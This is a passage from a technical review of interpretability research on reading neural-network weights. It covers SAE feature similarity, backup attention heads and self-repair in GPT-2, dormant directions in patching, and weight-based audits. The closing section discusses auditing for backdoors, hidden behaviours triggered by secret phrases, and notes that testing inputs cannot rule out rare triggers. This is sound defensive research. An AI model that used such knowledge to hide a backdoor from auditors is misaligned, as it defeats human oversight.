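Descriptions written from the weights can reveal patterns that are hard to see from the activations alone. Feature L12F619, for example, fires on many different words with no obvious connection. The contributing tokens show that it responds to references to something already mentioned, often marked by words such as "the", "this" or "former".

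CircuitLens had an average clarity of 0.62 on the 2.3 billion tokens that MaxAct\* used, compared with 0.43 for MaxAct\*. On a sample of 24 million tokens, CircuitLens scored 0.43, and adding the tokens found by WeightLens raised this to 0.51, so the weight evidence partly made up for having less text. In layer 12, however, CircuitLens scored only 0.27 even on the larger dataset.

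## Weight similarity and weight size as predictors of effect

In most of the weight-based methods described so far, analysts expect a component to affect a concept if its write vector points towards the concept, or expect it to matter if its weights are large. They also compare components by direction, and treat two SAE features with nearly parallel write vectors as the same feature.

### Same direction, different inputs

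Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that the directions of two SAE features put no limit on how differently they fire. Suppose a model's activations all lie along one direction $g$, with a strength $z$ that varies from input to input, and two features both have $g$ as their write vector. The first feature's activation is $z$ when $z$ is at most 2, the second's is $z$ when $z$ is above 2, and each is zero otherwise. Together they reconstruct every activation perfectly. Their write vectors have a cosine similarity of 1, but they never fire on the same input.

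To compare when two features fire, Suvorikova and colleagues use

$$\rho = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_1 a_2]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[a_1^2]\,\mathbb{E}[a_2^2]}},$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the two activations. This activation similarity is 0 if the features never fire together and 1 if their activations are always proportional. In the example it is 0.

For the converse case, suppose the model's activations are $z(g_1 + g_2)$, where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are perpendicular. One feature writes $g_1$, the other writes $g_2$, and both have activation $z$. The cosine between $g_1$ and $g_2$ is 0, and the activation similarity is 1.

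The first example is an extreme form of something SAEs do. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) mentions a feature for base64 text (a way of encoding data as characters) that split into three in a larger SAE, with one of the three firing on letters and another on digits. In an idealised split, two narrower features keep the original feature's write vector and divide its inputs equally between them. Each then has an activation similarity of 0.71 with the original feature and 0 with the other.

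Neither measure says what a feature does to the output. Let the matrix $J$ turn a small change in the model's activations into the resulting change in the output. If $J$ is the same for every input, the similarity between the effects of removing two features is

$$\rho \cdot \cos(J d_1, J d_2),$$

where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are their write vectors. Two features that never fire together therefore have a causal similarity of 0, however well their directions agree.

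The formula also contains the cosine between the vectors after the rest of the network has acted on them, which can differ greatly from the cosine before. Take write vectors along $u + 0.1v$ and $u - 0.1v$, where $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular and of length 1. Their cosine is 0.98. If $u$ has no effect on later layers, only the $v$ parts matter, and the two features push the output in opposite directions. Real models have directions that barely affect later stages, and GPT-2's last-layer neuron uses one to even out the probabilities. In a real network $J$ varies with the input, so the formula is only an approximation.

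### How often the measures disagree

Suvorikova and colleagues trained five SAEs on TinyStories-1M, a language model with about a million parameters. The SAEs had 64 features each and used the same training data, so they differed only in their random starting points. The table gives averages over the ten pairs of SAEs. The ranges cover two sets of test stories, one about animals and one about families.

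| | Direction (cosine) | Activation similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Average under the best one-to-one pairing | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Average with the most similar feature in the other SAE | 0.44 | 0.62–0.63 |
| Share of features with a partner at 0.7 or above | 1.1% | 28.7–30.9% |

At least 27% of the features therefore had a counterpart with similar activations but none with a similar direction. An analyst who matched these SAEs by direction alone would conclude that they had learned almost entirely different features.

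However, the two columns are on different scales. These SAEs keep 16 of their 64 features active on every token, so even unrelated features often fire together. Two independent features that each fire on a quarter of tokens, always with the same strength, have an activation similarity of 0.25. Chance raises direction similarity much less, since even the best match among 64 random directions in this model's 64 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.3. A cut-off of 0.7 is therefore stricter for direction than for activation. The SAEs are also unusually small, with no more features than dimensions.

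Direction was a better predictor in larger SAEs. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that 42% of features in one SAE had a counterpart in another whose read and write vectors both matched at 0.7 or above. Read-vector similarity correlated strongly with write-vector similarity, which matters because the read vector largely determines when a feature fires. Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of different sizes trained on one layer of GPT-2 small and found that, among pairs with a cosine above 0.5, direction similarity closely tracked activation similarity ($R^2$ = 0.87).

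This is consistent with the TinyStories result, where most of the disagreement came from features that fired similarly but pointed in different directions. A comparison limited to cosines above 0.5 leaves those pairs out. A high cosine between features of the same layer seems to be fairly good evidence that they fire together, but a low cosine is much weaker evidence that they don't.

There is no universal cut-off for "high" cosine similarity. Leask and colleagues added features from a larger SAE to a smaller one, one at a time. In GPT-2, features whose highest cosine similarity with any feature in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 tended to improve the reconstruction. Those above 0.7 tended to make it worse, because the combined SAE represented the same information twice. For SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B, they chose a cut-off of 0.4.

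### Matching features between layers

Researchers also use the direction of write vectors to follow a feature from one layer to the next. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) pairs each feature with the one elsewhere in the model whose write vector has the highest cosine similarity to its own. This needs no data, whereas matching features by correlating their activations needs a lot.

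Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, checked what this kind of matching finds. They trained three SAEs on Pythia-160M, one each on the residual stream before layer 8, the output of layer 8's MLP, and the residual stream after layer 8. They then looked for triples in which an earlier feature and an MLP feature together predict a later feature.

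To test a triple, they took tokens on which the earlier feature and the MLP feature were both active, removed the MLP feature's contribution, and measured how much the later feature's activation changed. They called the effect strong if the average change was at least two standard deviations of that activation. Matching features by cosine similarity would miss a triple if neither the earlier feature nor the MLP feature pointed the same way as the later one. In a smaller check on Gemma-3-4B, they tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked triples.

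| | Pythia-160M | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Triples tested | 262,735 | 30,000 |
| Triples with a strong effect | 38,125 | 12,139 |
| Share of these with both cosines below 0.7 | 88.0% | 53.6% |
| Share of these with both cosines below 0.4 | 62.1% | 18.9% |

Matching also produced false links. In Pythia, the MLP feature and the later feature had a cosine of at least 0.7 in 3,211 triples, and 957 of these (30%) showed no strong effect. The other 70% did show one, nearly five times the rate among all the triples tested, but they accounted for only 6% of the strong effects. Lowering the cut-off to 0.5 raised that share to 10%, and 66% of the triples selected then had a strong effect.

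In Gemma, direction predicted strong effects much better. The 30,000 triples with the highest cosine between the MLP feature and the later feature included 68% of the known strong effects. Selecting triples by the cosine between the earlier and later features instead captured only 14%.

The Pythia figures count triples, so the same MLP feature and later feature can appear together many times, with different earlier features. The score used to rank the candidates also favours triples in which the two features together predict more than the sum of their separate predictions. Both the counting method and the score could make direct, well-aligned connections look rarer than they are.

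Cosine matching also compares the wrong vectors for this purpose, because it uses the later feature's write vector. How much the MLP feature adds to the later feature's input depends on the MLP feature's activation and on the virtual weight between the two, which uses the later feature's read vector. The virtual weight would be a fairer test of what the weights can predict, though an imperfect one, because these SAEs keep only the most active features and removing one contribution can also change which features survive. The missed triples are therefore evidence against cosine matching, but much weaker evidence against using weights in general.

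### A perfect match that never fires

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) compares direction with effect in a network whose true features are known. The network compresses 32 features into eight dimensions and represents 22 of them well. Bal trained two SAEs on its hidden layer, a good one that keeps up to four features active at a time and a deliberately poor one that keeps up to 13. Bal matched each true feature to the SAE feature with the largest absolute cosine similarity to it. For each pair, Bal then gave the network 500 inputs containing only the true feature and removed the matched SAE feature to see what changed.

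In the first run, 17 of the 22 matches in the poor SAE and 2 of the 22 in the good one never fired, and removing them had no effect. According to the paper's abstract, the 17 passed the usual cosine cut-off of 0.90, but according to the body, only one did. A second run with newly trained SAEs gives a clearer count. Among matches above 0.90, 3 of 18 in the poor SAE and 2 of 22 in the good one never fired, with cosines between 0.986 and 0.9998.

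All five had the same cause. For example, true features 1 and 8 point in almost exactly opposite directions, and the good SAE learned a single feature for the axis they share. This SAE feature fires whenever feature 1 is present but never fires for feature 8, because SAE activations can't be negative. Yet when Bal forced its activation to a negative value, the network's output for feature 8 rose by 310 times the average change in the other outputs. The write vector can therefore be used to steer feature 8 even though the activation can't be used to detect it.

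Keeping the sign of the cosine would have prevented all five errors, because the true cosines were close to -1. The audit is therefore strong evidence against ignoring signs, but weaker evidence against using direction. Among matches that did fire, those with a higher cosine tended to have a more specific effect when removed. This correlation was 0.86 in the good SAE but only 0.47 in the poor one, so direction was less reliable in the poor SAE, where an auditor would most need a warning.

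Bal also tried 83 concepts on a published SAE for GPT-2 small, using eight prompts with each concept and eight without it to find a concept direction. Only seven concepts matched an SAE feature with a cosine of at least 0.5, and one of those seven matches never fired. With so few cases, the true share of matches that never fire could be anywhere from under 1% to nearly 60%. The seven matches were not very specific. Removing one typically changed the scores of its own concept's tokens only 1.6 times as much as the scores of other concepts' tokens. One SAE feature was the best match for eight of the 83 concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law.

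### Large output weights in an elliptic-curve model

The second reading, that large weights matter most, was a poor predictor of effect in a small transformer trained on a number theory problem (Konda, 2026, *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*). An elliptic curve is an equation such as $y^2 = x^3 + ax + b$, which has finitely many solutions in fractions if its rank is 0 and infinitely many if its rank is 1. The transformer receives 128 numbers derived from counting the curve's solutions in modular arithmetic and is trained to classify the curve as rank 0 or rank 1.

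The model is correct about 99% of the time, and its last MLP layer, which has 512 neurons, contributes most to the decision. Konda calculated each neuron's output weight, which is how far one unit of activation moves the decision towards rank 0 (positive) or rank 1 (negative). This is the product $w \cdot c$ from the contribution formula, with the decision as the concept, so it depends on both direction and length.

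The summed contributions of the five neurons with the largest output weights separated the classes barely better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.507 at best, where 0.5 is chance. Including the sixth raised it to 0.883. None of the ten neurons with the largest output weights was among the 100 whose average activations differed most between the classes. A neuron that fires equally on both kinds of curve, as neuron B did on every token, can't help tell them apart, whatever its weight.

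Konda then took the 20 neurons whose activations differed most between the classes. A simple classifier trained on their activations reached an AUROC of 0.992. The 20 neurons with the largest output weights reached 0.956 with the model's own weights. Part of this gap may come from training a new classifier and not from the choice of neurons.

Of the 20 neurons in the first group, 17 fire more on rank-0 curves and 3 fire more on rank-1 curves. Six vote against the class they fire on:

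| Neurons | Fire more on | Output weights | Vote for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Rank 0 | -0.24 to -0.27 | Rank 1 |
| 3 | Rank 1 | 0.19 to 0.21 | Rank 0 |

All three neurons that detect rank 1 therefore push towards rank 0. On average, the 20 neurons together contribute 9.71 towards rank 0 on rank-0 curves and only 1.19 on rank-1 curves, so the model classifies a curve as rank 1 mainly through the lack of a strong push towards rank 0. An analyst who read only the output weights would label six neurons as detectors of the wrong class.

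The weights correctly predicted the direction of the effect. When Konda removed one of the rank-1 detectors, the decision moved slightly towards rank 1, as the detector's positive weight implies. The six opposing votes matter little, since correcting their signs left the AUROC essentially unchanged.

### Large weights in image classifiers

Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, tested size at the level of single weights, although the title refers to neurons. They ranked every weight in three image classifiers by absolute size, and again by how much accuracy changed when they set that weight to zero. At most about 25% of the weights in the top tenth by size were also in the top tenth by effect. Unrelated rankings would agree on 10%, so size predicted effect only weakly.

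The low overlap may partly reflect measurement noise. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, removing one weight from a large network barely changes its accuracy, so the ranking by effect is unreliable.

Individual neurons in language models pose the same problem. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment with 50 groups of 100 neurons. Removing a whole group had a positive measured effect on reasoning in 90% of cases, but the effects of removing its neurons one at a time added up to a negative number in all 50. If the measured effects of single neurons are this unstable, a poor match between weight size and effect may reflect flaws in the effect measurement as much as flaws in weight size as a predictor.

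Size predicted the effect of large groups much better. Chen and colleagues sorted the weights by size into ten equal groups and disturbed one group at a time. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, lost on a dataset of small photographs.

| Change to the weights | Largest tenth | Second tenth | Smallest tenth | Random tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
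| Add a constant | 45.2 | 14.7 | 1.3 | 6.3 |
| Subtract a constant | 38.4 | 17.0 | 1.4 | 7.4 |
| Multiply | 74.4 | 5.1 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| Divide | 79.3 | 3.9 | 1.5 | 3.3 |

Multiplying or dividing changes a large weight more than a small one, so those two rows exaggerate the importance of size. Adding or subtracting a constant is a fairer test, and the largest weights still mattered most. However, the ranking covers the whole network, and layers with few inputs per unit usually have larger weights, so some of the difference in effect may be due to the layer rather than the size of the weight.

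In a third test, the researchers set groups of weights to zero, held them there, and retrained the rest. The networks did not recover from losing the largest tenth of their weights. When the researchers removed narrower bands within that tenth, the two ResNet models recovered almost fully from losing any band except one around the top 0.1%. Most large weights were therefore replaceable, even though disturbing them all at once without retraining was very damaging.

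### Where the two readings work

The direction of a feature's write vector best predicts the feature's effect when the feature is tied to a single word. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) selected features from SAEs for an eight-billion-parameter model using only the cosine between each write vector and the model's token embeddings. They kept features that matched one token far better than any other. All 2,872 selected features fired on the predicted token at least once in 4,096 test sequences. Removing the feature lowered that token's logit in 88.3% of cases, compared with the 50% expected if the logit were equally likely to rise or fall.

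These features were only about 0.3% of the total, and firing once in 4,096 sequences is an easy test to pass. The effects were also often small. In 30% of cases the logit changed by 0.1 or less, and after a removal the token usually returned to near its original rank among the model's predictions. But the weights correctly predicted an input that activates each feature and, in most cases, the sign of the feature's effect.

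They could do so because the feature writes roughly the vector the model uses to represent the token, so the same direction links the feature to an input and an output. Cho and colleagues found the same link when they started from activations. Among features that fire mainly on one word, vocabulary projection ranked that word first for 89%, compared with 12% for other features.

In the other successes too, the factors missing from the weights vary little or are already known. When SAEs describe the same layer, equal directions have equal effects on later layers, and similar write vectors usually come with similar read vectors. In Droste and colleagues' experiment, direction predicted the effect of MLP features that write directly along the later feature's direction, on tokens where the researchers already knew that the MLP feature was active. In a group containing a tenth of a network's weights,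 differences in how often each weight is used partly average out, so size is more likely to predict the effect.

The elliptic-curve model also fits this pattern. Across all 512 neurons, the largest output weights were a poor guide. But among the 20 neurons already identified as informative from their activations, every neuron with an output weight above 0.27 in absolute value pushed the output toward the class it fires on. These weights went up to 0.83.

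One apparent success of weight reading in that model relied on activations as well. Konda found that its most informative neuron weights the inputs much as the Mestre–Nagao sum does, a formula that number theorists use to estimate rank. For each prime $p$ up to a limit $B$, the formula uses the weight

$$\frac{\log p}{p \log B}.$$

Ranking the primes by the neuron's weights gives almost exactly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.997), but any steadily decreasing weights would score nearly as high. The ordinary correlation of 0.952 is better evidence. The paper's "learned input weights" are estimates, not parameters of the model. Konda ran the model on many curves and fitted the neuron's input as a weighted sum of the numbers for each prime, because attention and an earlier layer lie between those numbers and the neuron.

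## Components that act only when the network is altered

Interventions have so far served as a check on other evidence. For example, an interpretation of a component's weights was supported if removing the component changed the output as predicted. But an intervention also changes the network it is supposed to measure. Other components may respond to the change, and a patch may create an internal state that no input would produce. An intervention can therefore make a component look much more or much less important than it is in normal use.

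### Backup heads in GPT-2

The best-known case comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studies how GPT-2 small completes a sentence like "Mary and John were at the shop, and John handed a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. The paper measures performance as the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated name. This difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

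Attention heads 9.6 (head 6 of layer 9), 9.9 and 10.0 contribute most to the answer. Wang and colleagues call them name movers. At the end of the sentence, they attend mainly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output, while heads in layers 7 and 8 steer them away from "John". To test the copying, the researchers took the residual stream at a name early in the model, multiplied it by the matrix that determines what a head writes, and projected the result onto the vocabulary. The name was among the top five tokens over 95% of the time for each name mover, compared with under 20% for an average head. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, instead lower the logit of the name they attend to.

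The researchers then removed all three name movers at once, replacing their outputs with averages over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads now had large direct effects on the answer, and the researchers labelled eight of them backup name movers. Four behave much like the name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and the other two attend mainly to "John". The cut-off for including a head was arbitrary, and lists differ slightly. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) lists head 11.3 instead of the original appendix's 9.0.

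Most backup heads, like the name movers, write the name they attend to. This ability depends mainly on a head's own weights, which stay the same when other heads are removed, so the backup heads must have had it before the removal. But many heads have this ability. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) scores name copying from the weights alone. It correctly identifies all three name movers, but it also finds copying heads outside the published circuit, such as 8.11, and 31 extra ones in GPT-2 medium. Researchers can therefore use these weights to find candidate backup heads, but not to tell which of them will take over.

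A different part of the weights helps to explain why the backup heads are normally inactive. *Copy Suppression* (2023) combined the name movers' output matrices with the matrices that later heads use to decide where to attend. The name movers' output turns the backup heads' attention away from "Mary", so these heads attend to "Mary" more when the name movers are removed. The two negative heads, by contrast, attend to "Mary" partly because the name movers have already promoted that name, so they suppress it less after the removal. Wang and colleagues also observed this weaker suppression, and head 10.7 even had a positive effect after the removal. The 5% figure therefore combines extra copying by some heads with weaker suppression by others.

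Two of the eight backup heads, 9.0 and 9.7, can't have reacted to the removal of the name movers. They are in the same layer as two of the name movers and one layer before the third, so the removal doesn't change their input. They counted as backups because their effect was large enough after the removal, and any change in that effect must have arisen later in the network.

Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair, and it also occurs in models other than GPT-2. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) cites earlier work that found it between whole layers of Chinchilla 7B. It also cites *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), which found that layers reduce the effect of the layer just before them. Wang and colleagues guessed that GPT-2 learned to compensate because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during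 training, but they did not test this.

"Interpretability in the Wild" tested whether its circuit of 26 heads, including backups, responds to the removal of heads as the full model does. The test removed the same heads from both and compared the remaining logit differences. The circuit and the model gave similar results when the heads were chosen at random, but a search for the sets that made them differ most found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit reproduces the intact model's behaviour fairly well, but it poorly predicts what the model does when certain heads are removed.

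### Dormant directions

Patching can also mislead when no other component compensates. Researchers often want to patch a single direction in a component's activations and leave the rest alone. If $h$ is the activation vector on the current input, $h'$ the vector on another input, and $v$ a direction of length 1, the patched vector is

$$h + (v \cdot h' - v \cdot h)\,v.$$

Replacing a model's activation along one direction with its value from another input can change the output as though the model had seen that input, even when the direction does not carry the relevant information. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a direction may be the sum of a "disconnected" part, which varies with the input but affects nothing downstream, and a "dormant" part, which would affect the output if it changed but stays constant on normal inputs. The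 replacement changes the dormant part too, and this changes the output.

An example with two numbers shows this. Suppose the first is 1 when Mary's name comes first and -1 when John's does, but no later component uses it. The second is always 0, but the output would rise by 1 for each unit added to it. A researcher runs the model on a sentence with John first, where the state is (-1, 0), and patches from a sentence with Mary first, where the state is (1, 0).

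| What the researcher patches | Resulting state | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| Both numbers | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The first number | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The second number | (-1, 0) | 0 |
| The direction (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | +1 |
| The direction (1, -1)/√2 | (0, -1) | -1 |

The two states have values of -0.71 and 0.71 along the direction (1, 1)/√2. The patch moves the state by the difference, 1.41, along that direction, which adds (1, 1) to it. The two states differ only in their first number, but half of the movement goes into the second, which, unlike the first, affects the output. The result is (0, 1), a state that neither sentence produces.

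Makelov and colleagues found a real example in GPT-2 small, on the same sentence-completion task. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it changes the output in a chosen way. They wanted the model to act as if the two names had appeared in the opposite order. They searched the layer 8 MLP, which contributes little to this task according to Wang and colleagues, and the residual stream just after it.

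This problem is likely to arise in an MLP layer because the layer has 3,072 neurons but writes to only 768 dimensions. At least three quarters of the dimensions of its activation space are therefore disconnected from the layer's output, and the weights show exactly which ones. The residual stream has no such subspace, so there the researchers counted a direction as disconnected if it does not affect the three name movers' queries. The table shows how much of the logit difference each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

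| What they patched | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation vector | -8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The disconnected part alone | 0% | 13.9% |

The MLP direction loses most of its effect when the part of it that provably does nothing by itself is removed, and patching the whole layer slightly strengthens the right answer. The residual stream direction passes both checks. After the MLP layer's weights were replaced with random ones, the search still found a direction, and its effect was even stronger. Finding such a direction in an MLP layer is therefore weak evidence that the layer learned anything about the task.

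They found the same pattern when they changed facts in GPT-2 XL, such as making it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They also showed that such a patch is nearly equivalent to a small edit of the layer's weights. This may explain why researchers can edit a fact in layers that don't seem to store it.

### The reply and what remains of the dispute

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom had developed DAS, object to the word "illusion". They think these are facts about the geometry of activations that good methods should find. They also consider the evidence weak. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find any structure. They note that a patch could halve a logit difference by moving a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025, which changes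 nothing in practice.

That is true of the measure in general, but the normal logit difference here is about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1 for the right name. Removing 46.7% of it lowers the odds to roughly 6.5 to 1, a substantial change even though the right name is still more likely. Their criticism of the factual experiments seems stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so each may only produce one particular answer.

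Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for illusions rejects good explanations. They use a small network from the original paper, in which an input $x$ produces the hidden state $(x, 0, x)$ and the output is twice the second number plus the third. The third number carries the signal, but only 20% of the effect remains when they remove the disconnected part of its direction.

This result depends on the length of the stripped vector. Wu and colleagues leave it shorter than 1, whereas Makelov and colleagues patch along its direction, which amounts to rescaling it to length 1. With $x = 1$ and a patch from $x = 5$, the rescaled vector (0, 2, 1)/√5 gives the state (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, so the whole effect remains. (According to a footnote in the reply, rescaling should make the loss worse.) But the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, the supposed illusion in this network, also passes the test,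 because its stripped version lies along the same line. The example therefore shows that the test can miss bad explanations, but not that it rejects good ones.

Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that their results could also mean that the layer contains two real mechanisms, which the patch separates. In the two-number example, these would be the directions (1, 1)/√2 and (1, -1)/√2, which both carry the order of the names and whose effects of +1 and -1 cancel. The researchers think this is unlikely, because such directions should exist in almost every MLP layer between two communicating components, and even in layers with random weights.

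Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, address part of this dispute by measuring the effect of a learned direction against the effect of patching the whole state at the same place, which requires no training. To a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so a part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect.

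Patching a single learned direction often changes the output more than patching the whole state. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction trained on movie reviews and patched just before the output changed the answer 2.98 times as much as patching the whole state. In another test sentence, patching a learned direction at one position inside the model had about half the effect of changing the entire input, although patching the whole state there did almost nothing. Much of the excess comes from training that keeps rewarding larger effects. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the effect of changing the entire input, most of the excess just before the output disappeared.

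The comparison measures the size of an effect, not its mechanism. In the three-number network, the misleading direction has exactly the same effect as the whole state, so the comparison does not flag it. GPT-2's residual stream direction, which Makelov and colleagues consider faithful, has a larger effect than the whole state (140.7% against 123.6%). Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore leave open whether such an excess is an illusion. Much of the remaining disagreement seems to be about which question is being asked. GPT-2's MLP direction is poor evidence of how the model normally tracks the order of names, but good evidence that someone could change the model's answer by intervening there.

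### Counterweights and relays

Ahmad and colleagues question the idea of self-repair, usually understood as backup components reacting to the loss of a main one. They argue that the backup components were already counteracting the main component in the intact model, and that removing it only leaves them less to counteract.

In one study, four language models with seven to nine billion parameters judged whether factual statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, much of the verdict depended on one or two neurons, called the core. Replacing the core's activations with those from the partner statement removed 53% to 57% of the models' preference for the right answer.

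Instead of simply removing the core, they varied its activation in steps. If the core's activation is $a$ on the current statement and $a'$ on its partner, with midpoint $m$, then setting it to a value $v$ gives a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}.$$

A dose of 1 leaves the core unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and -1 gives the core its partner's activation. Any ablation has a dose, but the experimenter usually doesn't know it. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. Setting it to zero gives a dose of -2 on the true statement, which more than reverses the signal. On the false statement it gives a dose of 2, which doubles the signal the ablation was supposed to remove. Replacing the activation with its average over a balanced dataset gives a dose near 0 on average, but on some pairs the dose was as large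 as 5.1 in either direction.

At each dose, the researchers measured how much other components contributed to the right answer. They replaced a component's activation with its value on the partner statement, in the same altered model, and recorded how far the preference for the right answer fell. Between doses of -1 and 1, the contribution roughly followed a straight line,

$$E(\lambda) = E_0 + \gamma\lambda.$$

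A component with a negative slope $\gamma$ is a counterweight, which opposes the core's signal. One with a positive slope is a relay, which passes the signal on. For example, neuron 7,088 in layer 38 of Gemma-2-9B has a slope of -0.73 and an $E_0$ of -0.33 on true statements. The line gives these contributions:

| State of the core | Dose | Neuron's contribution to the right answer |
|---|---|---|
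| Normal | 1 | -1.06 |
| No difference between true and false | 0 | -0.33 |
| Partner's activation | -1 | +0.40 |

The same slope describes the neuron before and after the loss of the core, although a researcher who compared only the first two rows might conclude that the neuron had compensated for that loss. Even the positive value in the last row needs no repair mechanism, because the core now favours the wrong answer and the neuron still opposes it.

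Of 81 components that the core could influence, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The ratio of counterweights to relays may not hold elsewhere, because the researchers chose components whose vocabulary projections included words about truth or falsity. Straight lines explained 65% to 91% of the variation at doses left out of the fit. Curves with one extra term predicted the responses at these doses considerably better, so the response isn't exactly linear. But it is smooth, which counts as evidence against the idea that the components suddenly switch on when the core's signal disappears.

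The account fits GPT-2's backup heads less well. When Ahmad and colleagues varied name movers 9.6 and 9.9, seven of the ten later heads they examined followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Head 10.7, already known to suppress names, had a slope of -0.89, while the next steepest slope was -0.13. Heads 10.1 and 10.6 had slopes too close to zero to distinguish from no response, yet they are among the four backup heads that most resemble name movers. The experiment also left the third name mover in place, so it didn't reproduce the removal that revealed the backups. Ahmad and colleagues do not rule out components that have no slope in the intact model and act only after an ablation.

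### Predicting the slope from the weights

The weights partly predict the slope, which describes how strongly a component responds to the core. For each component, Ahmad and colleagues took the largest absolute cosine similarity between the core's write vector and the component's read vectors. They expressed it in standard deviations above the average for 2,000 random readers in the same layer. The rank correlation between this score and the size of the slope was 0.55 in Llama-3-8B, 0.73 in Mistral-7B, and 0.82 in both Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B.

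The score predicts the order of components but not a value for each. It can't distinguish a counterweight from a relay, because two components can read the core's signal equally strongly and push the answer in opposite directions. It covers only what a component reads directly, so it misses influence through attention patterns. It also tracks the size of a component's contribution in the intact model about as well as it tracks the slope, so it may reflect general importance to the verdict as much as a specific link to the core.

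A high score doesn't guarantee any link either. Neuron 4,538 in layer 22 of Qwen has one of the highest scores in the study, 14 standard deviations above average. But neither core neuron can influence it, because one is in the same layer and the other is two layers later.

For GPT-2's heads, Ahmad and colleagues scored the query, key and value weights separately. Only the query scores predicted the slopes, with a rank correlation of 0.82 across ten heads. This agrees with *Copy Suppression*, which found that the name movers affect where later heads attend.

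### What an ablation says about normal operation

Suppose a component adds 3 to the right answer's logit and a counterweight responds by subtracting 1. Removing the component lowers the logit by only 2, because the counterweight also stops subtracting 1. Both figures are correct, since 3 is what the component adds in normal operation and 2 is what the network loses without it. If a backup responds to the removal by adding 2, the logit doesn't change, even though the component had been adding 3.

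A large drop in performance after a component is ablated shows that the intact network's output depended on that component, for the inputs tested and relative to the chosen replacement value. A small drop shows only that the network can perform nearly as well without it. To find out whether the component was contributing, one has to measure its output in the intact network and trace where that output goes.

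The contributions of other components after an ablation show how the altered network behaves. They are evidence about normal operation only if something links it to the altered behavior, such as a slope that holds across the range of activations that real inputs produce. Without such a link, a backup component may be doing something that it never does on ordinary text. Likewise, if patching a direction has an effect that disappears when the whole state is patched, the direction may not have that effect in normal operation.

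Finding backup components requires altering the network. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows that measurements of single components in the intact model can fail to distinguish dormant backups from irrelevant components. Its method removes the main components first, then ranks the others by how much more their removal matters than it did in the intact model. This recovered the known backup heads in GPT-2, and the researchers also applied the method to eight other models. The resulting list is a poor description of how a model normally works, but one needs it to predict how the model will behave after pruning or editing.

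## Audits that cannot run the model on every input

Ablation and patching show what a network does on the inputs researchers try. Auditors also care about inputs nobody has tried, such as a secret phrase that triggers a backdoor (a hidden behaviour trained into a model). If a component does not activate on any of $n$ independent inputs, an auditor can conclude with 95% confidence only that it activates on less than about $3/n$ of inputs from the same source, and any stronger conclusion has to draw on the weights.

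### Language models that read weights

In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that a general-purpose language model could read and edit the weights of other neural networks without special training, which they called weight-space programming. Many follow-up studies appeared within weeks. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 210 tasks, such as repairing a damaged network, merging two networks or finding the largest output a network can produce. Astra received the weights and could write programs to analyse them, but it could run the network at most 50 times and could not train anything.

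GPT-6 Astra passed 1,218 of 1,461 attempts (83%), and in 570 of those passes it never ran the network. Its pass rate depended on where the answer came from.

| What determines the correct answer | Passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| The weights alone | 448 of 448 | 100% |
| The weights and stated statistical assumptions | 256 of 271 | 94% |
| Behaviour on real data that the model never received | 514 of 742 | 69% |

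In one family of tasks, the answers lay far beyond what any run could show. Each network has 23 ReLU neurons, receives no input, and updates itself at every step by

$$h_{t+1} = \text{ReLU}(W h_t + b).$$

Each of its four outputs repeats after a fixed number of steps, and the model had to give these four periods exactly. A period can exceed $10^{13}$ steps, but a permitted run covers only 1,024.

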